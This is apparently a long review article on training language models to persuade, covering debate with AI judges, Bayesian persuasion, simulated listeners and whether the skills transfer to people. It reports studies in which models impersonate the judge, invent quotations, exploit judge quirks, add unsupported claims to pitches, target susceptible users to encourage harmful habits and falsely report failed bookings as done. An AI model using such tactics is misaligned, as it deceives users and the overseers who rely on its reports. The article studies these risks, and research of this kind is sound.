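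One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types whichever letter is on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model counted $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, because each of the first seven letters might or might not remain, and assumed that letter 9 always came next. But letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, so the total is 704. The model followed its wrong answer with repeated assurances that the logic was sound, some written as if by the judge, and the judge accepted it.

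When the researchers added a critic, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge but still took unjustified shortcuts. The critics often pointed out real gaps. For example, one explained in a few sentences that the proposer's claimed minimum could never occur, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. Some critics quibbled over the wording of the problem instead, which rarely won them a majority of the verdicts.

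The researchers also told some proposers to give wrong but convincing answers. During training, these proposers abandoned the instruction and went back to solving the problems correctly. The researchers suspect that this was the easier way to win, which is some evidence that the truth was easier to defend in this setting. Critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and they often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

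### Why the results differ

Critique length is probably part of the explanation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in preliminary experiments without a length limit, critics wrote more and more, exploited the judge's preference for long replies and won almost every debate. According to the researchers' post, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed, so they consider judge exploitation the probable default without such limits. Wells and colleagues let their critics write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) per turn, several times the length of a 150-word critique.

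The DeepMind researchers also point to the models' starting skill and the difficulty of the questions. Qwen3-30B had already largely mastered the dataset that Wells and colleagues used. If 95 of 100 proposals are right, a critic can win only five debates honestly and must mislead the judge to win more. If a third of the proposals are wrong, as they were early in the DeepMind experiment, a critic can gain much more by looking for real errors. But Wells and colleagues limited how long their models could reason, which probably caused more mistakes, so their critics may have had more real errors to find than this comparison suggests.

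The critic's advantage over the judge probably matters as well. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that involved no training, debate improved a measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points for the three pairs of models in which the critic had this advantage, and made no difference for the other two. A critic can have little advantage over a good judge on easy questions.

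The judge's strength also matters. The DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Although the critiques were short, critics began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them. This looks much like what Wells and colleagues saw. When the proposer had a final reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable and the proposals were more accurate, although the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

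No experiment varied all these factors one at a time. The evidence for word limits is the most direct, since the DeepMind researchers ran similar debates with and without them, but the runs without limits were preliminary. Word limits also have a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

The DeepMind researchers accept in their post that a critic may lie, and compare it to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they would use only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic is useful if it makes that answer more reliable. They still regard the critics' bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws as ways of exploiting the judge, and want to reduce them.

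This defence is reasonable for mathematics but less reassuring about persuasion. The same model plays both roles, so the one that solves users' problems has also practised attacking correct solutions. We couldn't tell from its accuracy in mathematics whether it had learned to attack sound arguments in other conversations.

### Manipulation, or a skill specific to one judge?

A critic that wins by writing at length has learned to exploit a quirk of its judge. Invented quotations and emotive attacks are more worrying, because the critic could also try them on people, and most people would call that manipulative. How much this matters depends on whether the tactics work on anyone other than the judge.

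Ways of exploiting one judge often work on others. After the self-play described earlier, Zhou showed the answers to judges that had played no part in training. A Llama judge accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 48 per cent before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92 per cent, up from 76. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55 per cent. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained against one judge could deceive stronger judges from other developers. But the consultants trained by Arnesen and colleagues were less successful with a second judge.

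Many of Zhou's judges seem to have relied too much on the answer they were given. Telling a judge to recompute the answer didn't help much, and it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so it could accept wrong answers to at most 7 per cent of them.

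That remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a small judge that usually got the answer wrong did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. Open-ended debates, such as one about school uniforms, have no single answer for the judge to write down, and Zhou leaves such questions to future work. The results also don't show whether people share the weakness, since all the judges were language models with broadly similar training.

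Exploitation can also spread from one question to another. When the DeepMind researchers used only a fifth of their training problems, a model trained on verified answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for a model trained on the judge's approval. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes similar errors on every question. This is a reason to test whether a critic's habits also appear in debates about politics or health.

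It is also unclear whether critics recognise that their criticism is unfounded. The DeepMind researchers trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So a critic may be able to recognise a correct solution but still struggle to convince the judge that it is correct.

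A researcher could privately ask a trained critic whether a solution is correct and compare its answer with what it tells the judge. If the critic privately accepts solutions that it tells the judge are wrong, it is misleading the judge rather than making an honest mistake. The researcher could also adapt the earlier test for flattery by telling the critic that the next judge ignores emotive language and seeing whether it changes tactics.

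To find out whether the tactics work on people, researchers would have to show people the critiques. People who couldn't solve the problems themselves could read the same objection in either emotive or neutral language. If the emotive version made them reject more correct solutions, the critic would have learned a tactic that also works on people. Wen and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators, but their experiment didn't involve debate.

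These tests look for false or misleading arguments, but a debater can also influence its judge while winning honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge rejects only errors above a certain size. By adjusting each probability slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chances of winning, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper measures the information conveyed, not whether anyone believes it. But ordinary arguments allow a similar freedom. A model could win the debate about uniforms using only true facts, and choose the ones that also make a particular supplier look good.

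## What do models learn by persuading simulated listeners?

A model can also practise persuasion on a simulated listener, such as a parent who dislikes school uniforms, instead of against an opponent who argues back. In some experiments, the listener rates their agreement before and after the model makes its case, and the model is rewarded for the increase. In others, the listener chooses between two messages or gives a reply a thumbs up, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of message the listener preferred.

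The reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and a frozen listener, like a frozen judge, keeps its weaknesses throughout training. The model could learn to give better reasons, but it could also learn to leave out inconvenient facts, exploit one listener's quirks, or lie.

### Persuading a rational listener without lying

Leaving out facts can persuade even a listener who reasons perfectly, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 with their theory of Bayesian persuasion. In their model, a sender decides what information a receiver will get, and the receiver updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then acts.

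Their best-known example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The courtroom judge wants to convict only the guilty, and convicts a defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor presents no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty.

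He can do better with a less informative investigation. Suppose he picks tests and witnesses that always point to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also point to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. He has to report the result whatever it is. The evidence then points to guilt with probability

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

and when it does, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

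$$\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough to convict. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendants | Evidence points to guilt (convicted) | Evidence points to innocence (acquitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60 per cent. A rational receiver's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average 0.3, the belief she started with. If she convicts a share $c$ of defendants and believes each time that guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, her average belief is at least $0.5c$. So $0.5c$ can't exceed 0.3, and $c$ can't exceed 0.6.

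The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation, yet half the people she convicts are innocent. He gets twice as many convictions as he would have with full disclosure. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

Checking a model's statements for errors would not detect this kind of influence. It is also not covert in Susser and colleagues' sense, because the judge understands the prosecutor's method.

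The prosecutor's advantage also depends on his commitment to report every result. In an ordinary conversation, a model can look at the facts before deciding which to mention. A rational parent would allow for this, and might take the model's silence about cost as a sign that uniforms are expensive. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) studies Bayesian persuasion in dialogues without a prior commitment. But its trained persuaders learned from a larger model's successful dialogues, about 1,700 per set-up from DeepSeek-V3.1, rather than from their own.

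### A small persuader and a larger listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used the theory to design a training exercise in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (the sender) was trained to persuade a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model (the receiver). The researchers built about 2,700 training scenarios from claims in four collections of arguments, including ChangeMyView and Anthropic's persuasion experiment. After each message, the receiver chose a stance from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support), and the sender's reward was the increase in this score.

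The table shows the average gain after three rounds of conversation. The untrained and trained senders are the same 3-billion-parameter model before and after training. DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of the larger models in the study.

| Receiver | Untrained sender | Trained sender | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
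| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training made the sender about 80 per cent more persuasive to its usual receiver, an increase of only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. With a single message instead of three rounds, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. A second reinforcement learning algorithm produced similar results.

The improvement persisted with both unfamiliar receivers and was larger with Mistral than with the receiver used in training. The researchers conclude that the sender had not simply learned to exploit one model. This is reasonable, but all three receivers are small models from about the same period and may share weaknesses. The gain with Qwen was also small, and on ChangeMyView claims the trained sender did slightly worse than the untrained one after three rounds.

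The gap between the trained sender and the frontier models of the time depends on the receiver. With Llama as the receiver, the trained sender achieved less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain and did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.04) and GPT-4o (0.62). With Mistral, it came within 0.14 points of DeepSeek-R1. Mistral was so easy to persuade that even the untrained sender moved it further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

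It is less clear that the sender learned anything like the prosecutor's strategy. In the researchers' examples, training led it to include more information and to express its claims with better-judged confidence. They also found that receivers with medium to high initial confidence in a claim generally moved furthest. This roughly matches the theory, but most theories of persuasion would also predict that a firm opponent is hard to move. Although the study set out to examine persuasion without deception, the reward depended only on the receiver's stance, so a false statement that moved the receiver would have earned as much as a true one.

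To check the receiver's behaviour, the researchers had 45 people review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama receiver. The reviewers generally found the direction and size of the receiver's changes in stance reasonable. But they were judging the receiver's changes rather than their own, and earlier evidence suggests that simulated listeners are often poor guides to what would change a person's mind.

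### Anticipating the listener's objections

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025), named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, gave a small persuader model two tools for finding what holds a listener back. Before each message, the model lists three objections the listener might have. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the listener agrees with each one. In the uniforms example, it might predict that the parent is firm about cost but unsure whether uniforms stifle self-expression, and the persuader could use that prediction to plan its next message.

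Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite. To allow for this, Han and colleagues asked the listener to rate both from 0 to 4. If $s(Q)$ is the rating for the claim and $s(\neg Q)$ the rating for its opposite, the agreement score is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}.$$

A parent who rates uniforms 1 and the case against them 3 has a score of 0.25. If she rates both 2 after the next message, her score rises to 0.5. The reward is the rise divided by the distance that was left to full agreement (a score of 1), which is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If her score instead falls to 0.125, the reward is the change divided by her previous score, −0.125/0.25 = −0.5. The model therefore gets a larger reward for the same rise when the listener is already close to agreeing. It also received smaller rewards and penalties for things such as format and repetition.

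Han and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter persuaders, one Qwen and one Llama, against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen listener. The figures below are average increases in the 100-point agreement score across three sets of topics. "RL" means reinforcement learning without the two tools.

| Listener | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, RL | Qwen, ToMAP | Llama, untrained | Llama, RL | Llama, ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
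| Qwen2.5 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

Training made both persuaders much more effective with the listener they trained with. The Llama persuader also improved with the two unfamiliar listeners. But reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader less effective with Phi-4 than it was before training, and ToMAP only restored it to about its untrained level. So training with one listener can make a persuader less effective with another, which a test without Phi-4 would not have shown. Averaged over all three listeners, the Qwen persuader with ToMAP scored 17.5, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o and 17.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

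A better prompt probably could not have produced these gains, because the persuader had to practise with the predicted objections and attitudes before it could use them. Adding them to the untrained Qwen persuader's prompt barely changed its score with the training listener (8.4 without them, 8.2 with them), and telling it to think longer raised the score only to 8.7. Fine-tuning it on its own successful conversations added less than one point on average.

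The persuader trained without the tools repeated itself more as training went on. The repetition may have helped, since Moore and colleagues found that repetition alone can sway an ordinary simulated listener. But when Han and colleagues extended the conversations from three turns per speaker to ten, this persuader's progress levelled off and then partly reversed, leaving it barely ahead of the untrained model. ToMAP kept gaining and finished almost 12 points ahead of the untrained model.

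GPT-4o labelled the tactics in the conversations, and its labels show that the ToMAP persuader looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and relied less on rhetoric, social appeals and authority. This is encouraging, but a concession can be sincere or a trick to win trust, and the labels don't distinguish between the two. Readers of 100 of the conversations predicted the listener's reported attitude with 78 per cent accuracy, so the listener's ratings usually matched what it had said, but the readers weren't asked whether the arguments had persuaded them.

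### Training the listener as well

Training a persuader's partner to resist can keep the persuader from relying on a fixed partner's weaknesses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called GAIA in *Battling against Tough Resister*. Its persuaders haggle over second-hand goods, argue with people who post hate speech or ask for donations to charity, with models playing all the opponents. Some earlier negotiators that learned by self-play have haggled with real people, but GAIA has not.

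Each side has a small planning model that chooses a strategy for the next turn, such as showing empathy or asking a question. A language model, usually GPT-3.5, then writes the reply. After each conversation, the persuader's planner receives a reward for success, and the resister's planner receives the negative of that reward. Training alternates between conversations and updates to both planners, so the resister gets harder to persuade as the persuader improves. The persuader also faces resisters of differing ability.

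A persuader and a resister trained against each other can cycle through strategies, each learning to beat the other's latest one. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether the pair is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They freeze the resister and continue training the persuader, then do the reverse. They stop training if neither gains more than a small amount.

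GAIA succeeded in 69.3 per cent of price negotiations, compared with 65.9 per cent for the best earlier method and 42.9 per cent for a language model with no strategy planner. In the charity conversations it succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 and 10.5 per cent for the other two. Training the resister accounted for much of GAIA's advantage over earlier planners. When the researchers removed the resister's planner during training, success in price negotiations fell to 63.6 per cent. GAIA's lead over the best earlier method was larger against tough resisters (49.2 per cent compared with 44.1) than against weak ones (60.3 per cent compared with 57.7).

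These results support training both roles, but they don't show that a language model became more persuasive. The models that wrote the replies didn't learn anything, and GAIA learned to choose which kind of reply to request. Human evaluators who read the haggling transcripts judged GAIA successful more often than its rivals (59 per cent, against 54 for the next best), but none of the systems tried to persuade the evaluators themselves.

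Another problem is that the resister earns more reward whenever persuasion fails, even if the persuader is right, so it may learn to be stubborn instead of discerning. A persuader trained against it would become good at wearing down someone who won't listen to reason. It would be better to reward the listener for ending up with true beliefs, but that isn't possible when the task has no correct answer, such as agreeing on a price for a second-hand bicycle.

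Some newer systems train against a listener whose character varies but whose underlying model stays fixed. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* trained a 4-billion-parameter persuader on 1,800 scenarios against a frozen 14-billion-parameter listener. Each scenario gave the listener its own hidden motives, kind of resistance and initial level of trust, and the conversation ended after the listener's third rejection. This variety should discourage tricks that work on only one character. But because the same model plays every character, a trick that exploits a flaw in that model could still work on all of them.

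### Deception that nobody requested

In these experiments the model is told to persuade, so it unsurprisingly becomes more persuasive. It would be more worrying if practice taught models to deceive even when their instructions forbid it. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by having models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users.

The researchers used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, who compared the pitches and chose one. The researchers trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The election task used biographies of congressional candidates instead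 of product descriptions, and the social media task used news articles. In every task, the researchers instructed the model to remain faithful to the source.

El and Zou measured success by having the trained models compete with their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples per task. To detect harm, they asked GPT-4o a specific question about each message, such as whether a post contained numbers absent from the article. The table gives four of the results for text feedback.

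| Model and task | Win rate against untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In some examples, the trained model clearly included details that its source didn't support. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After text feedback, the pitch described it as soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

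Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but the relative increases make the change sound larger than it was. Qwen's unsupported numbers on social media rose by 189 per cent, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales together with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. After training on the preferred pitches, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, while its sales barely increased.

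The increase in deception is also too small to explain most of the success. Llama's additional misleading pitches made up 0.32 per cent of its total. Even if they all won, and honest pitches would have won half the time, they would add only 0.16 points to its win rate, out of a gain of 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points. So most of what the models learned was probably something else, perhaps a livelier style, with the increase in false claims as a side effect. But the calculation leaves out any deception that GPT-4o wasn't asked to detect.

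El and Zou checked the detector on 100 messages, ten with and ten without each kind of harm. It agreed with human labels in about 90 per cent of cases for most harms, but missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The check was too small to show how many of the detector's rare alarms are false. The detector's questions are also narrow, so a true statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere would count as disinformation, while a lie without a number would not. The detector also counted populist phrases such as "take back" as a harm, though many people would call them ordinary campaign language.

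The results depended partly on how El and Zou described their simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education, income and location instead of biographies, training still raised the win rates. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but unsupported numbers in election messages did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help test whether the customers' preferences caused the increase in misrepresentation. If misrepresentation also rose in that model, the cause would be the fine-tuning itself.

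A small test with people found a similar gain. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy, though they didn't spend any money. They chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. At the rates measured earlier, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the test shows that people liked the new style but gives almost no evidence about whether deception works on them.

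### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

The simulated customers did not particularly favor false claims. In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if some users do reward harmful replies. Over several rounds, they trained safety-tuned models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

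One kind of simulated user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rated the model highly for giving it. Another asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. A third asked political questions, and a fourth wanted advice on whether to do something risky. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had gone through, agree with extreme political opinions and play down the risks.

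Only some of this is persuasion. A model that endorses a user's politics is flattering the user, whose opinion needn't change. In the advice setting, however, the model increased how often simulated users took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues designed these users to enjoy the experience and rate the model more highly afterwards, a set-up they call unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such a reward, but not how often real users would provide one.

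In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers divided users into those who would reward encouragement of their habits and those who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible to encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still advising everyone else responsibly. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

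Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two users who differed only in character. It encouraged the susceptible one and gave the other appropriate advice, so it had not simply learned to encourage everybody. But training had included both types of user, so the model may have learned a fixed response to each without working out what would influence them. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, though they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

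Another model, GPT-4o-mini, produced most of the harm figures by checking the conversations for specific behaviour, such as lying about a booking. The simulation recorded whether users took the risky action. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, even in models that behaved harmfully with every susceptible user. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, these tests showed no difference from the untrained model. A developer who relied on them, or on conversations with a random sample of typical users, would probably conclude that the model was safe.

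Removing the behaviour was difficult too. Mixing in conventional safety data improved scores on standard tests but had little effect on the conversations about harmful habits, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often did not flag this as harmful.

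## Do skills learned from other models carry over to people?

A language model rarely gets to try an argument on a person and learn from the result. It trains on an enormous amount of human writing, and it may also train on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. But a model trained on thousands of posts about school uniforms can pick up how parents talk about them without having tried several arguments on similar parents and learned which ones worked.

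Paying people to be practice partners is slow and expensive. Other models are much cheaper but may be poor substitutes. Chen and colleagues found that models playing the listener did little better than chance at identifying which replies had changed people's minds, and Moore and colleagues found that mere repetition could sway an ordinary simulated listener. A model could therefore practise for a long time and learn mostly how to persuade other models.

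A model may already have learned more about persuasion in pretraining than this argument assumes. Pretraining data include attempts at persuasion and their results, such as ChangeMyView threads in which people say which reply changed their mind. Practice might only need to bring out that knowledge, and a crude simulated listener could be enough for that. But these records can mislead, since a reply may have succeeded because the person was already wavering, and a model trained only on the thread can't try a different reply on the same person.

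Some features of a message may work on almost any audience. Relevant evidence and a clear explanation should help persuade both a model judge and a person, and Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive to people just by telling them to supply facts. Practice with other models should carry over to people if it mostly teaches a model to use evidence and explain clearly, but tricks that depend on one model's quirks should not carry over.

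Persuading people may also take less social skill than the argument assumes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models can persuade without planning around another person's state of mind. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders tried to get people to choose a particular policy. The people had been told what to value and earned a bonus for choosing well. The researchers kept only 184 of 413 games, mostly because many people's first choice of policy didn't suit their assigned values. The experiment tested an existing model, so it doesn't show what practice with models would add.

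Four studies from 2024 come closer to testing transfer directly. Their models are now old, and each study measured something different.

### Bargaining with people after self-play

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to play a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, but each has a private list of what the items are worth to them. They exchange messages, then each privately claims a share of the items. If the two claims cover every item without overlap, both players score the value of their items, up to 10 points each. Otherwise, neither scores.

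The researchers varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items are worth $X$ to her and the other player's items are worth $Y$ to him, her reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y.$$

In the original game, $\lambda$ is 0 and her reward depends only on her own items. With $\lambda = 1$ the game is fully cooperative, and with $\lambda = -1$ it is strictly competitive. A deal worth 7 points to her and 5 to him would give her a reward of 7 in the original game, 12 in the cooperative version and 2 in the competitive one.

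In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the transcripts with above-average rewards and repeated the process up to ten times. In the main experiments, the model saw no examples of human bargaining. The researchers then collected 1,175 games between people and models from different stages of training, and paid the people according to their scores.

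| Game and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals completed before | Deals completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Original, person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 with people. These ratios are large mainly because the untrained model played so badly. It invented items, contradicted what it had just agreed to and submitted claims in the wrong format. When GPT-4 played itself with no training on the game, it scored 4.3 in the original version and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

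Most of the improvement with people came from completing more valid deals. In the original game, the untrained model completed valid deals with people in 13.3% of games and averaged about 0.8 points per game, or 6.0 per completed deal. The trained model completed them in 76.5% of games and averaged about 4.9 points, or 6.4 per completed deal. At 6.0 points per deal, the higher completion rate alone would have raised the average score to about 4.6, which accounts for roughly 3.8 of the 4.1 points gained. This calculation is approximate because the scores are rounded and may not come from exactly the same stage of training as the completion rates.

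Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the individual games. In games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when the researchers excluded failed deals. In self-play, the same exclusion lowered it only from 0.44 to 0.34. The model apparently learned to strike somewhat better deals with itself, but this didn't carry over to people. The researchers found no sign that it had learned high-level negotiating tactics.

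Fine-tuning the model on 300 games between humans worked about as well as self-play, giving it a score of 4.8 with people in the original game. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

The strictly competitive game is the closest of the three to persuading someone who resists, and self-play failed there. The models got better at reaching deals with themselves, but in preliminary tests even the best ones routinely failed to reach deals with people. They also didn't improve against GPT-4, which played 100 games against the model from each round.

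Training made the models' messages more accurate. GPT-4 checked the self-play messages for lies about an item's value, impossible proposals and contradictions of an earlier agreement. The share with at least one of these problems fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the original game and from 24 to 4 per cent in the cooperative one. A 2017 study of the same game by Mike Lewis and colleagues had found that self-play increased deception. The newer figures don't separate lies from mistakes, so the models may have become more competent without becoming more honest.

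The experiment shows that a model can learn from self-play to cooperate with people on a task with clear rules. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the task didn't require changing anyone's opinion. The reward was also based on the rules, so there was no judge whose errors the model could exploit.

The human games also show roughly what practice with people costs. Liao and colleagues invited 60 workers and paid participants $37.50 each on average, so a game cost just under $2 if all 60 took part. At that price, the 5,000 games in ten rounds of self-play would have cost about $10,000 with human partners. A large developer could easily afford that, although reinforcement learning on open-ended conversations might need many times more.

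### Misleading a model and misleading people

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to mislead another model, then tested whether it also misled people. They used written solutions to school mathematics problems instead of dialogue. One model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family.

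The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful", by writing correct and convincing solutions, or "sneaky", by writing incorrect ones that looked correct. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let $s$ be +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward was

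$$R = \begin{cases} sV' & \text{if } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover therefore did best with a wrong answer that the verifier rated unusually convincing. A wrong but unconvincing answer received −1. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, using the known answers. Unlike the frozen judges in many other experiments, each new verifier learned from the tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers.

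The sneaky solutions became more subtle over time. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The steps were all reasonable except the division of 1,150 by 400, which the solution gave as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up therefore gave four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate's share came to $100 instead of $75.

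In the main experiment, 75 human contractors then judged solutions from different rounds, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Across almost 16,000 judgements, they were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and more of them were correct. A model trained only to get the right answer solved even more problems, but people found its solutions much harder to judge. So training with a small verifier taught the prover to write solutions that people could check.

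People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training progressed, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues show the decline only in a graph, say that accuracy was still comparatively high and call the study potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or careless by the later rounds. They may also have improved with practice, which would have hidden part of the decline. The result suggests that deception learned against a model can transfer to people, but does not reliably show how much.

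Another condition in the same pilot was closer to ordinary persuasion training: the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. The contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds of training, but there were too few contractors to rule out an effect.

The verifier's size also mattered. When trained with a verifier about one ten-thousandth of its size, measured by training compute, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as itself, the prover solved many problems, but people found its solutions hard to follow. Verifiers of intermediate size worked better. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but the result is a reason to doubt that a stronger model is always a better stand-in for a person.

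Training the prover to be easy to check also reduced its accuracy somewhat. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution. A similar division could help research on persuasion. If only the rewriting model practised persuasion, and it had to keep the same facts and conclusion, any improvement in persuading people would have to come from the presentation.

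### Debaters selected to convince a model

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether speeches chosen to convince a model also help people. The debates used QuALITY questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, a setup similar to the later training experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo drafted 16 versions of each speech, and another copy, which also couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive. This method, called best-of-N selection, doesn't train the debater.

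The researchers recruited and trained 30 people as judges, then kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the debates, each side gave three speeches of up to 150 words, and a program checked the quotations, as in the other reading experiments. The table shows how often the judges chose the right one of two answers.

| Judge | No speeches | Consultancy | Debate |
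|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
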